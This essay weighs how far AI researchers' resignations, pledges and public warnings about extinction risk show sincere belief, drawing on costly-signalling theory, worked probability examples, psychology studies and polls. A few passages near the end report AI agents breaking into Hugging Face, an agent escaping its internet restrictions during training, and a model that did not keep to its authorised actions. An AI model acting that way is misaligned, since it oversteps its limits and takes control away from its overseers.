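Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, at a time when leaving was expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June and was hoping for a valuation of up to $2 trillion. It listed in November at $1.5 trillion, according to *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP interview with Coxon published in The Standard. His first shares would have vested shortly before the listing. He could not have sold them immediately, because many employees cannot sell most of their shares until spring 2027. Still, an employee who did not fear AI would have had an obvious reason to stay for another two months.

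Ordinary complaints about an employer don't explain Coxon's departure very well either. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. Someone who only thought OpenAI was careless could have moved to Anthropic, as Coxon already had.

However, Coxon still owned an undisclosed number of shares in OpenAI, where he had worked for about three years. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, so even a tiny stake could be worth a lot if the company lists in 2027 as planned.

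The first effect of owning OpenAI shares is to make losing the Anthropic shares easier to bear. Economists often assume that doubling a person's wealth benefits them equally whether they start rich or poor. Suppose the Anthropic shares were worth $2 million (an invented figure). Staying would multiply the wealth of someone with $200,000 in savings by 11. It would multiply the wealth of someone with $5 million in OpenAI shares and no other savings by only 1.4. On the economists' assumption, leaving would hurt the first person about seven times as much.

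In the earlier worked example, a non-believer had a 1% chance of resigning and forfeiting the shares. If a second fortune raised that chance to 3%, the resignation would make the observer 61% sure that the researcher was sincere, instead of 82%. The observer's probability that the catastrophe claim is true would rise from 5% to 6.9%, instead of to 8.3%.

The OpenAI shares also weaken Coxon's answer to the charge of hype. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he still stood to gain if OpenAI's valuation rose. Someone who thinks that talk of extinction helps to sell AI could therefore still suspect a marketing stunt. But that suspicion is hard to reconcile with Coxon accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly and telling AFP that only political action would slow them down. A law that slowed OpenAI would presumably make his shares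 worth less, so in this respect he resembles the criminal in the persuasion experiment who argued for stronger courts.

On 9 November at Stanford University, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon why he had kept the shares. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He added that he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. People mocked him online, and a few days later he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations.

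The answer at Stanford should probably lower an observer's confidence in him, but it is hard to say by how much. Suppose half of believers in his position would have kept the shares, compared with nine in ten non-believers. The probability that he is sincere would then fall from 61% to 46%. The figure for believers could easily be higher, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2030 may want to enjoy the money while there is time, and someone who thinks donations achieve nothing has little reason to make them. A man managing his image would also probably have prepared a better answer in the two months he had.

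Coxon told the same audience that he was unsure whether he had been right to leave, and that he might go back to an AI company. He wondered whether he could have done more good by staying and working on safety, so his doubt isn't a sign that he had stopped worrying. But someone who expects to be able to return gives up less by resigning.

Leaving also brought rewards. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile based partly on an interview with Coxon, reports that some AI enthusiasts see his exit as part of a coordinated plot to bring in regulation that favours the biggest companies. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Some of them quickly helped spread his statements. This help doesn't reduce what he gave up, but it shows that a community was ready to welcome him, and someone who didn't believe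 in the risks might have enjoyed that welcome too. He now plans to work for a nonprofit, perhaps on AI safety.

Coxon's earlier behaviour makes a long-planned campaign less likely. Will DePue, a former colleague, described him as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. When a friend tried to persuade him to stop working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, because it might be dangerous, he carried on. He had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI, at school, so his fear didn't come entirely from his work. But he said he had assumed that governments would slow AI development if necessary, and that progress in mathematics had been much faster than he expected. His resignation is therefore somewhat more informative than that of someone who joined the industry already convinced.

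Many people who saw Coxon's resignation may not have known that he lost shares by leaving. Mills reported the loss a day after the announcement, when Coxon's post already had more than 115 million views. People who read only the post could judge his words and his decision to leave, but had to guess what leaving had cost him.

### Wealth and age

Hinton gave up a much smaller share of his wealth. He was 75 when he left Google in 2023, and ten years earlier he and two of his students had sold their company to Google for $44 million. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, but he also told interviewers that it was time to retire. Many people of his age and wealth would have left without any fear of AI, so the resignation itself is weak evidence that he fears it.

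Hinton's words are stronger evidence than his resignation. He had spent about half a century developing neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems, and he said that part of him now regretted his life's work. A scientist who thought the technology safe would have little reason to cast doubt on his own legacy. Hinton was also about to retire, so he had less need than a younger researcher to impress investors or employers. He could still have had other motives, since his warnings brought him a much larger audience.

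Kokotajlo, who was in his early thirties, took a much larger risk. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI, although he expected the refusal to cost him vested shares worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI withdrew the threat after journalists reported on it, and he kept the shares. The display is just as strong, because he expected to lose them when he refused.

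An unworried employee who wanted to move on would almost certainly have signed, so Kokotajlo's refusal is very good evidence that he cared about being free to criticise OpenAI. It is less direct evidence that he feared extinction, because people also refuse gagging clauses out of anger or principle. He then started a group that forecasts how AI might develop, which is more consistent with fear of extinction than with a personal quarrel. Coxon, who was still at OpenAI, said he took note of the departures from its safety team, including Kokotajlo's, though he stayed in the industry for about two more years.

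Sam Altman's case shows that a sacrifice can reveal little even when it turns out to be enormous. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, turned down shares in the company early on. His co-founder Greg Brockman accepted shares that were worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. But Altman could not have known that when he declined, and he was already rich from other investments. He now says he regrets the decision and has called it "a big trust-destroying thing", presumably because people wondered what else he was getting out of the job. If observers can't see why someone would give up so much money, they may suspect a hidden motive rather than conclude that the person is sincere.

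### What the person said on leaving

Sharma led the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic until February 2026. In the letter he posted on leaving, he warned that "the world is in peril," listed several connected global crises, and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not say why he was leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) pointed out. He planned to study poetry, according to *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns*.

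Sharma may have given up a lot of money. When he left, Anthropic was in talks to raise funds at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'*, and nine months later it listed at more than four times that. But he would have kept any shares that had already vested, and how much he lost on the rest isn't public.

Even if Sharma gave up a lot, an observer could not tell which belief his sacrifice supports. He could have feared extinction, lost faith in his employer, or decided that poetry mattered more to him, and the letter is consistent with all three. His resignation is good evidence that something troubled him, but it should barely change anyone's estimate of how likely the catastrophe claim is to be true.

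News coverage can hide this problem by grouping departures together. The Entrepreneur article also covers Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI in the same week. She objected to the company's advertising strategy and to ChatGPT's potential for manipulating users, and neither objection requires a belief about extinction. The article also mentions two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI who had just quit, but quotes neither on safety. At most one of these four departures, Sharma's, can therefore be counted as a warning of catastrophe. Other people openly leave AI companies for ordinary reasons. Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, for example, left Anthropic at about the same time as Sharma to pursue new ventures.

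Robinson was much more specific when he gave his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, after three and a half years at OpenAI. He wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and needed the kind of safety culture found in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*.

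Robinson had helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He could therefore see for himself whether colleagues were careful, whereas nobody has yet seen a superintelligence. The ratio *t* ÷ *f* in the earlier formula is probably higher for his claim than for Coxon's, so the same degree of sincerity should do more to convince an observer of Robinson's claim.

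That movement is towards a narrower claim, however, because someone can agree that OpenAI is careless and still doubt that carelessness will lead to extinction. OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in August and distributed the work among other teams. People often leave after a reorganisation, so an outsider who knew about the change might also reasonably wonder whether Robinson left for that reason, though nothing in the reports suggests it.

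Coxon's reasons fall somewhere between Sharma's and Robinson's. He named a specific danger, AI that improves itself, and told AFP that it could produce highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. This is clear enough for an observer to know what he believes, but his job gave him only limited means to check the prediction.

### Where they went next

A researcher's next job affects how much they gave up by leaving and what their departure shows about their beliefs. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, left in 2024 for its rival Anthropic. According to Wccftech's *OpenAI Loses Another Founder to Amazon Backed Anthropic*, he said he wanted to "deepen" his focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was not leaving over any neglect of alignment at OpenAI. Companies that hire from one another often offer recruits shares to replace those they leave behind. A researcher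 with no fear of AI might have made the same move for the work or the money, so the move adds very little evidence of Schulman's beliefs beyond what he said.

Benton moved in the other direction, leaving Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. He later wrote on X that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human, and that "we may not survive this." As a nonprofit, METR can't offer him shares in a company heading for a trillion-dollar listing, so the move probably cost him a lot of money. Anyone who mainly wanted money would have stayed at Anthropic or gone to a rival.

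But METR also offers interesting work and the respect of people in AI safety, and Benton already worked on safety. He may have moved because he thought he could do the same work better there. That would still suggest he cares about the risk, but it wouldn't show how likely he thinks extinction is. Few outsiders would have heard of the move if Coxon had not resigned soon afterwards.

The two departures may also not be independent pieces of evidence. Benton and Coxon competed together for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Three of the team's six members later worked for AI companies. Benton and Coxon's long acquaintance makes it more likely that they share information and opinions, including mistaken ones, though it doesn't show that either persuaded the other to leave.

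Irving, who is less famous, also left the companies. He worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then became chief scientist at Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body, and now has the same role at an organisation called Resolution. In October 2026 he wrote in *Time* that there is about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of AI smarter than humans, according to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*.

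Government research usually pays less than a leading AI company, so Irving's move is some evidence that he takes the danger seriously. It is weaker evidence that he puts the risk as high as 50%, because someone who put it at 5%, or who just wanted to work in public service, might have taken the job too. He had also worked on AI safety at OpenAI as early as 2018, so the move wasn't much of a career change.

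Bengio changed his research focus more clearly. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. From 2023 he devoted more and more of his research to preventing AI from causing a catastrophe. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI systems, with about $30 million from donors. He also gave up his post as scientific director of Mila, the research institute he had founded in Montreal.

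Bengio spent years on a subject in which he was not yet an authority, and told colleagues that their shared life's work might be dangerous. These were his main sacrifices, since as a professor he had no job at an AI company to resign from and no unvested shares to forfeit. Someone who didn't believe in the risk would have had to give up the chance to spend those years on something they thought more important. The length of Bengio's commitment therefore makes it less convincing to explain his move by the funding and influence that came with it, or by the fact that famous scientists often take up new subjects late in life.

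The change is also informative because Bengio's concern came after decades of work on the technology, which suggests he was responding to what he saw. But most outsiders don't know what he used to work on, so they are likely to see only a scientist whose job is to worry about AI. Some may suspect him of exaggerating the danger to raise money for LawZero. Hinton's departure from Google took less effort, but outsiders could understand it much more easily.

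### Money promised and money paid

The largest sums are promised gifts from Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. In October 2026, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, put their combined holdings at about $99 billion. By the November listing, the share price had risen and the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If the founders' shares fell in line with the company's value on the first day of trading, the pledge then lost about $15 billion. The amount the founders had given stayed the same throughout these changes in the pledge's value.

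They were not legally bound either. Anthropic's own filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, a point Canelakes (2026) made in the headline *'Voluntary, revocable'*. A founder who doubted that AI was dangerous could make the same promise without immediately paying anything. Breaking it would be embarrassing, so the promise is some evidence, but much weaker evidence than a payment.

The pledge also has no clear connection to AI risk. Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) reports that the founders have not said when or where the money will go, which has left AI safety groups guessing. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one of them would soon give to a savings programme for children. Two of the founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, discussed which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students, long before Anthropic existed.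 An interest in charity explains the pledge at least as well as fear of a catastrophe does.

Percentages can make such a gift look more painful than it would be. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, reports an estimate that Clark is worth $23.3 billion. If nearly all of that is Anthropic stock, he could give away 80% and still have about $4.7 billion. Kokotajlo risked a similar share of his family's wealth, but would have had only about $300,000 left. Losing the money could have changed where his family lived and how soon he had to find another job. Clark could fulfil his pledge without changing his daily life, though he would give up a great deal of power over how the money is used.

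Anthropic's employees can also donate shares, and the company matches their gifts, in some cases with three dollars for each dollar given. About half of the staff take part, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. At that rate, a gift of $100,000 would bring a charity $400,000, but the employee gives up only $100,000. The match is a good reason to give for anyone who cares about any charity, and employees can support causes such as global health and animal welfare. Taking part therefore shows little about what employees think of AI, although a gift to an AI safety group could show more.

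Tuna and her husband Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, have done more than promise. They invested early in Anthropic, and in 2025 they moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. They have funded AI safety for years through Coefficient Giving, which gave Redwood Research a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Redwood, a nonprofit, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

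This money has a traceable link to AI risk, and giving up the stake counters the suspicion that the couple talk about danger to raise the value of their investment. But they are donors rather than AI researchers, and they can afford the loss. Coefficient Giving has also directed more than $8 billion to causes that include global health and animal welfare, so its total spending is a poor measure of how much they fear AI.

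In January 2015, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for research on keeping AI safe. Forbes put his fortune at about $12 billion that year, so the gift was less than 0.1% of it, equivalent to about $80 for someone with $100,000. Even mild concern about AI would explain a gift of that size. He helped found OpenAI later that year.

A charity may hold far more wealth than it spends on its cause. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.025% of the value of those holdings. The shares came from the company's restructuring, so neither figure measures a personal sacrifice by OpenAI's founders.

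Public examples of AI researchers who have already given most of their wealth to reduce AI risk are hard to find. Some may have done so privately, but a private gift can't persuade outsiders. Coxon's pledge would come close if his OpenAI shares make up most of what he owns. Its purpose is clearer than that of the Anthropic founders' pledge because he has promised all the money to AI safety organisations, though he hasn't named them. So far it is only a promise, and he made it under pressure. If OpenAI lists in 2027 and he gives the money away, the gift will be much better evidence of his belief than the promise, but fewer people may notice by then.

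## Researchers who state the risk and keep building AI

In his resignation post, Coxon wrote that a common response to warnings about AI is "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" His answer, which Financial Express (2026) reproduced, was different for each of his former employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

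Outsiders hear about a few researchers who leave AI companies, but they also know that thousands stay. If leaving is evidence that a researcher fears AI, staying must be evidence that they don't. It may be very weak evidence, though, if researchers who fear AI would often stay anyway.

### What staying shows

A credibility-undermining display, or CRUD, is an act that a person would be unlikely to perform if they held the belief they profess. For example, someone might warn that blue mushrooms are poisonous and then eat them. Henrich's equations include no penalty for such acts.

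A researcher who warns about AI and keeps building it resembles someone who says mushrooms are poisonous and keeps eating them, but a researcher who believes the warning has less reason to stop. The eater can avoid the poison by stopping, whereas a researcher who resigns is in as much danger as before, because the company will probably hire someone else and a catastrophe would kill former employees too.

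In the earlier worked example, 10% of believers and 1% of non-believers resigned, so 90% of believers and 99% of non-believers stayed. An observer who starts with a 31.5% probability that a researcher is sincere should lower it to 29.5% if the researcher stays and raise it to 82% if the researcher resigns.

Outsiders who find Coxon's question damning probably assume different resignation rates. If they expect half of believers to resign, a researcher's staying lowers the probability that the researcher is sincere to 19%, or to 4% if they expect nine in ten to resign.

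### The less careful rival

Marks, the Anthropic team leader who backed Coxon's account, thinks companies keep building AI because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible developers, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). A researcher can accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and still stay in the job if they think a less careful rival would otherwise build superintelligence first.

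This defence is more convincing for safety work than for pretraining. Marks works on safety and wrote that he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. Someone with that hope would need a special reason to leave. Staying in a safety job may be slight evidence of fear, because people who see no danger have less reason to choose such work. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. A frightened researcher who does that work has to believe that the world is safer if their employer stays ahead.

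However, a researcher who had no fear of AI and liked the salary could offer the same defence without giving anything up. The defence is therefore not evidence that a researcher is sincere, though it does explain why staying is poor evidence of insincerity.

An observer can try to tell the two researchers apart by how they respond to a slowdown that applies to everyone. A frightened researcher who races only because rivals do should welcome it, while one motivated by money usually wouldn't. The frightened researcher should also accept precautions that barely slow the work, and should want to know whether the rivals really are less careful.

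Coxon thinks people are too quick to assume this. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports his warning that companies can use an exaggerated fear of OpenAI or China to justify moving faster. In his post, he wrote that anyone trying to solve alignment in a hurry should have "extraordinary confidence" that there is no better way. A researcher who weighed the alternatives and still disagreed with him could be sincere, but one who had never considered them would be harder to believe.

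### One resignation among thousands

The number of people who stay also affects how much evidence one resignation provides. Suppose that in a given year one in 1,000 believers and one in 10,000 non-believers resign in protest, so a believer is still ten times as likely to resign. As before, 60% of researchers believe the catastrophe claim if it is true and 30% if it is false. The chance that any one researcher resigns is then 0.064% if the claim is true and 0.037% if it is false.

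An outsider who starts at 5% hears that at least one person has resigned with a warning. If each of *n* researchers has probability *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Researchers who could have resigned | Chance of at least one resignation if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim after the news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.64% | 0.37% | 8.3% |
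| 3,000 | 85% | 67% | 6.3% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 5.0% |

A resignation is unlikely among ten researchers unless something has worried them, but among 30,000 somebody was almost certain to resign anyway, so the news should not change the outsider's mind.

An outsider who learned that *exactly* one of 3,000 had resigned should lower the probability that the claim is true from 5% to 3.9%. Given the figures, the average number of resignations would be 1.9 if the claim is true and 1.1 if it is false, and one is closer to 1.1. The size of the group makes almost no difference to the probability that the person who left was sincere, which stays at about 82%.

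The calculation treats the researchers' opinions as independent, so it overstates how much an outsider can learn by counting them. It also assumes that the outsider knows nothing about what the people who stay believe, but two of them said publicly what they believe after Coxon resigned.

### Employees who agreed in public

Hubinger, who still led alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He thought the company was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down."

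Outsiders may learn more about what AI researchers believe from these statements than from the resignation, because the statements describe the people who stayed. If most of the staff are frightened and still go to work, the small number of resignations is a poor measure of how many believe the claim.

An admission like Hubinger's could itself be a credibility-enhancing display. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an employee with no fear of AI would have had little reason to announce that the company had no plan for controlling its future products. Hubinger's words are more convincing if they harm his own interests, as with the convicted criminal who argued for stronger courts.

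It is hard to tell how much Hubinger risked. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts, according to International Business Times Australia, and it had already published warnings of its own. In its August risk assessment, the company described the risk of a catastrophe from automated AI research as low but said it was less confident of this than before. Hubinger may have expected his managers to tolerate a blunter warning, and colleagues who share his fears may have admired him for it. Neither he nor Marks gave up anything comparable to Coxon's shares.

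The two parts of his statement also differ in how convincing they are. "AI could kill all humans" can pass for a boast about the technology's power. It is much harder to see how a company benefits when its head of alignment science admits that the company doesn't know how to control that technology. Marks's remark about commercial incentives is similar, since it gives an unflattering reason for his employer's behaviour.

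### Scandals and hypocrites

The calculations above show how a careful observer should respond to people who don't act on their warnings, but real observers may respond more strongly, or not at all. In *CREDs, CRUDs, and Catholic Scandals*, Turpin, Andersen and Lanman (2018) made a first attempt to test this experimentally.

The experimenters told 185 Irish Catholics that the study was about emotion and memory for news stories. Participants read two unrelated stories and then, depending on their group, a third about a cleric who gave his life for others, an unrepentant clerical abuser and the institution's complicity, or cookery. They then sorted religious words as "real" or "imaginary" as fast as they could, which was meant to reveal beliefs they might not admit to. They also answered questionnaires about their religious beliefs, Catholic identity, and how far they rejected Christianity.

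Neither the martyr story nor the abuse story reliably affected any of these measures. For example, rejection of Christianity averaged 60.6 after the abuse story and 59.9 after the cookery story. As in the surveys described earlier, people whose parents had acted on their religion gave more religious answers.

This result may not apply to AI. The participants still called themselves Catholic after more than two decades of abuse revelations, so people whom a scandal could drive away had probably already left. The study could reliably detect only effects that explained about 5% of the variation in the answers, so it might have missed one as small as the effect of a climate researcher's home on support for a policy, which explains only 1% (*d* of about 0.2).

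Most outsiders also have no lifelong view of superintelligence to defend. Turpin and colleagues cite an experiment with less familiar claims by Willard, Henrich and Norenzayan (2016), in which people were more willing to bet that a counterintuitive statement was true after someone secretly working for the researchers had acted as if they believed it.

Scandals may also take time to have an effect. In *Religion, Identity, and Preferences*, Klein Teeselink and Melios used clergy abuse scandals to study the effects of leaving Catholicism, with data on millions of American college freshmen. Their method works only if the scandals made some people stop identifying as Catholic. Those people may still believe in God, just as someone disgusted by AI companies may still think AI is dangerous.

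People's dislike of hypocrites is better established. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) proposed that hypocrites annoy us because their condemnation of others sends a false signal about their own conduct. The researchers tested this in five online studies, which the Association for Psychological Science summarises in *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*.

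In the first, 619 people read about characters who might have done something wrong, such as cheating in a chemistry exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. The second study found that condemning something improved a character's reputation more than simply denying having done it. In the third, people thought less of someone who condemned illegal music downloads and then made one than of someone who falsely denied making them. (A later replication with 338 people found that both were unpopular, but no reliable difference between them.)

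The fourth study is the most relevant to researchers who stay. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act but admitted sometimes doing it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the fifth study, admitting to an unrelated offence didn't help.

Hubinger and Marks resemble the honest hypocrites, because anyone who reads their posts can see where they work. Marks also explained why the companies continue building AI. If these results carry over to AI, outsiders who know the facts probably won't think less of them for their warnings. But the participants judged character, so an outsider could forgive Hubinger for staying and still think his risk estimate is far too high.

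*On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies with 3,545 participants on people who said that lying is sometimes acceptable and behaved accordingly. It concludes that others can judge this flexible position more harshly than hypocrisy. A researcher who explains that building a dangerous technology is sometimes justified may get the same reaction.

Outsiders may also want the warning to be wrong. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* proposes that people are most likely to accuse someone of hypocrisy when they want to dismiss a message that threatens them. A prediction of extinction is extremely threatening, which might explain why people so often ask why researchers keep building AI. The question can still deserve an answer even if people ask it to dismiss the warning.

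### Pledges, letters and pauses

Outsiders judge both companies and their employees. A company's conduct is evidence of what its executives believe, but customers, investors and regulators also influence that conduct.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. It argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Executives who feared a catastrophe could make this argument sincerely, but those who didn't would also have wanted to drop a promise that might one day cost them a lot of money. The decision is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic's executives fear a catastrophe.

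Anyone who took Anthropic's pledge as a sign of sincerity should now give the company less credit for it, because Anthropic withdrew the pledge when it decided that keeping it might require too great a sacrifice. At least it did so openly, rather than leaving the pledge in place and breaking it later.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier," published in July 2026, comes closer to the test suggested earlier, which was whether people in a race would welcome a slowdown for everyone. Financial Express counted 1,386 signatories from leading AI companies. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, four of his co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter noted that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated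 AI development. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"* noted that Marks attached the letter to his posts about Coxon.

Signing the letter fits the belief well, but the signatories risked little by doing so. They asked for the ability to slow down later, and junior staff had little reason to expect trouble for signing something their own executives had signed. A leading company might also profit from rules that made it harder for others to catch up. The letter is therefore some evidence of concern, but it would be stronger evidence if the signatories had backed a specific law that reduced their own income.

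Amodei responded to Coxon similarly. He said he agreed with him "much more than I disagree," according to paddo's personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. A junior researcher can plausibly think that leaving would change nothing, but a chief executive has much more influence over the company, so he has to rely entirely on the argument about rivals.

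TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* claims that Anthropic refused to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release. If that is accurate, and Anthropic had no good reason such as security, the refusal would be a stronger credibility-undermining display than staying in the race, because a company frightened of the risk could presumably allow outside testing without falling far behind. The column also points out that companies calling for more government responsibility want a huge expansion of data centres.

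OpenAI took more expensive steps. It stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

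Delays are costly for a company that is competing for customers and preparing to go public. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and even an executive who dismissed the risk of extinction would want to prevent another break-in. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI has trouble controlling its present models, but much weaker evidence that its executives accept the catastrophe claim. The pauses also didn't stop OpenAI from developing more powerful models. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time.

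### The marketing charge

Some critics think the companies benefit from the warnings. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the stock market listings. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) and Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* make related arguments. Ball describes extinction as a story the industry has imposed.

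A milder version of the charge does not assume dishonesty. 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a discussion among editors at the technology site TechCrunch. One of them, Kirsten Korosec, suggested that many researchers and executives may be truly worried, but that their warnings also show off what the models can do. Investors might value a company more because its models seem dangerous.

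If she is right, the warnings are weak evidence that the people giving them are afraid. They would be evidence against that fear only if unworried people were more likely than worried people to give them. Even then, an insincere warning would not show that AI is safe.

The usual answer to the charge is that Coxon lost his shares by leaving. Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch editor, similarly distinguished Coxon, whose career suffered, from executives who often talk about risk. The answer doesn't apply to people who stayed and still own shares.

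A third editor, Sean O'Kane, thought recent incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face made companies look as if they hadn't fully mastered their own models, and didn't look like polished publicity. He joked that Anthropic's lawyers must be working out how to tell investors that its technology might destroy humanity and that this would be bad for business.

Researchers also expressed these fears when AI companies had less to sell. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. A single survey answer barely affects a company's share price, so marketing is a poor explanation for these answers.

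Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion in November, so its staff's warnings about AI didn't put investors off altogether. Nobody knows what the company would have been worth without those warnings, so the valuation doesn't show whether they helped.

Critics can reject the catastrophe claim without accusing anyone of lying. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Coxon is in a position to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. He also defends Coxon against false stories about his career and politics, but rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* takes a similar view. It describes mostly left-leaning critics who dismissed the warnings as an attempt to scare people, and presents that response as too easy. It also questions the researchers'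 estimates, because most of the researchers know very little about the fields in which they imagine an extinction would begin.

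## Whether outsiders were persuaded

Marcus and the other critics follow AI professionally, so their reactions are weak evidence of how outsiders saw Coxon's resignation. Opinion polls are better evidence, but they need careful reading. Millions of people may see a post without changing what they believe, and even people who change their minds about AI may not act on it.

### Attention

Coxon's post got more than 115 million views within about a day. By 13 September it had 169 million, which paddo put at 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI. That implies Leike's post had about 6 million views.

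A view means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen. The total counts some people several times and includes others who scrolled past.

The forfeited shares can't explain much of the early spread, because many early readers probably didn't know about them. Seniority doesn't explain it either, since Leike had led a team at OpenAI and Coxon was almost unknown. A more plausible explanation, given in the Hindustan Times profile, is that worrying news about AI had been building up for some time and Coxon's post triggered a reaction to it.

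### One question since 2023

Pollsters have to repeat a question in the same words to measure a change in opinion. The polling company YouGov has done this by asking Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the question on 3 April 2023, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults on 20 November, the figure was 43%. Between the two polls, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about AI in news media around the world. The polls and the date of his resignation could, on their own, be misread as evidence that he reassured people, but he probably didn't.

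The share fell further before it rose. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used what seems to be the same question and found 36% concerned. YouGov then found concern rising again during 2025. These changes came before Coxon joined Anthropic, so the figure can evidently move by several points for reasons unrelated to him.

In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

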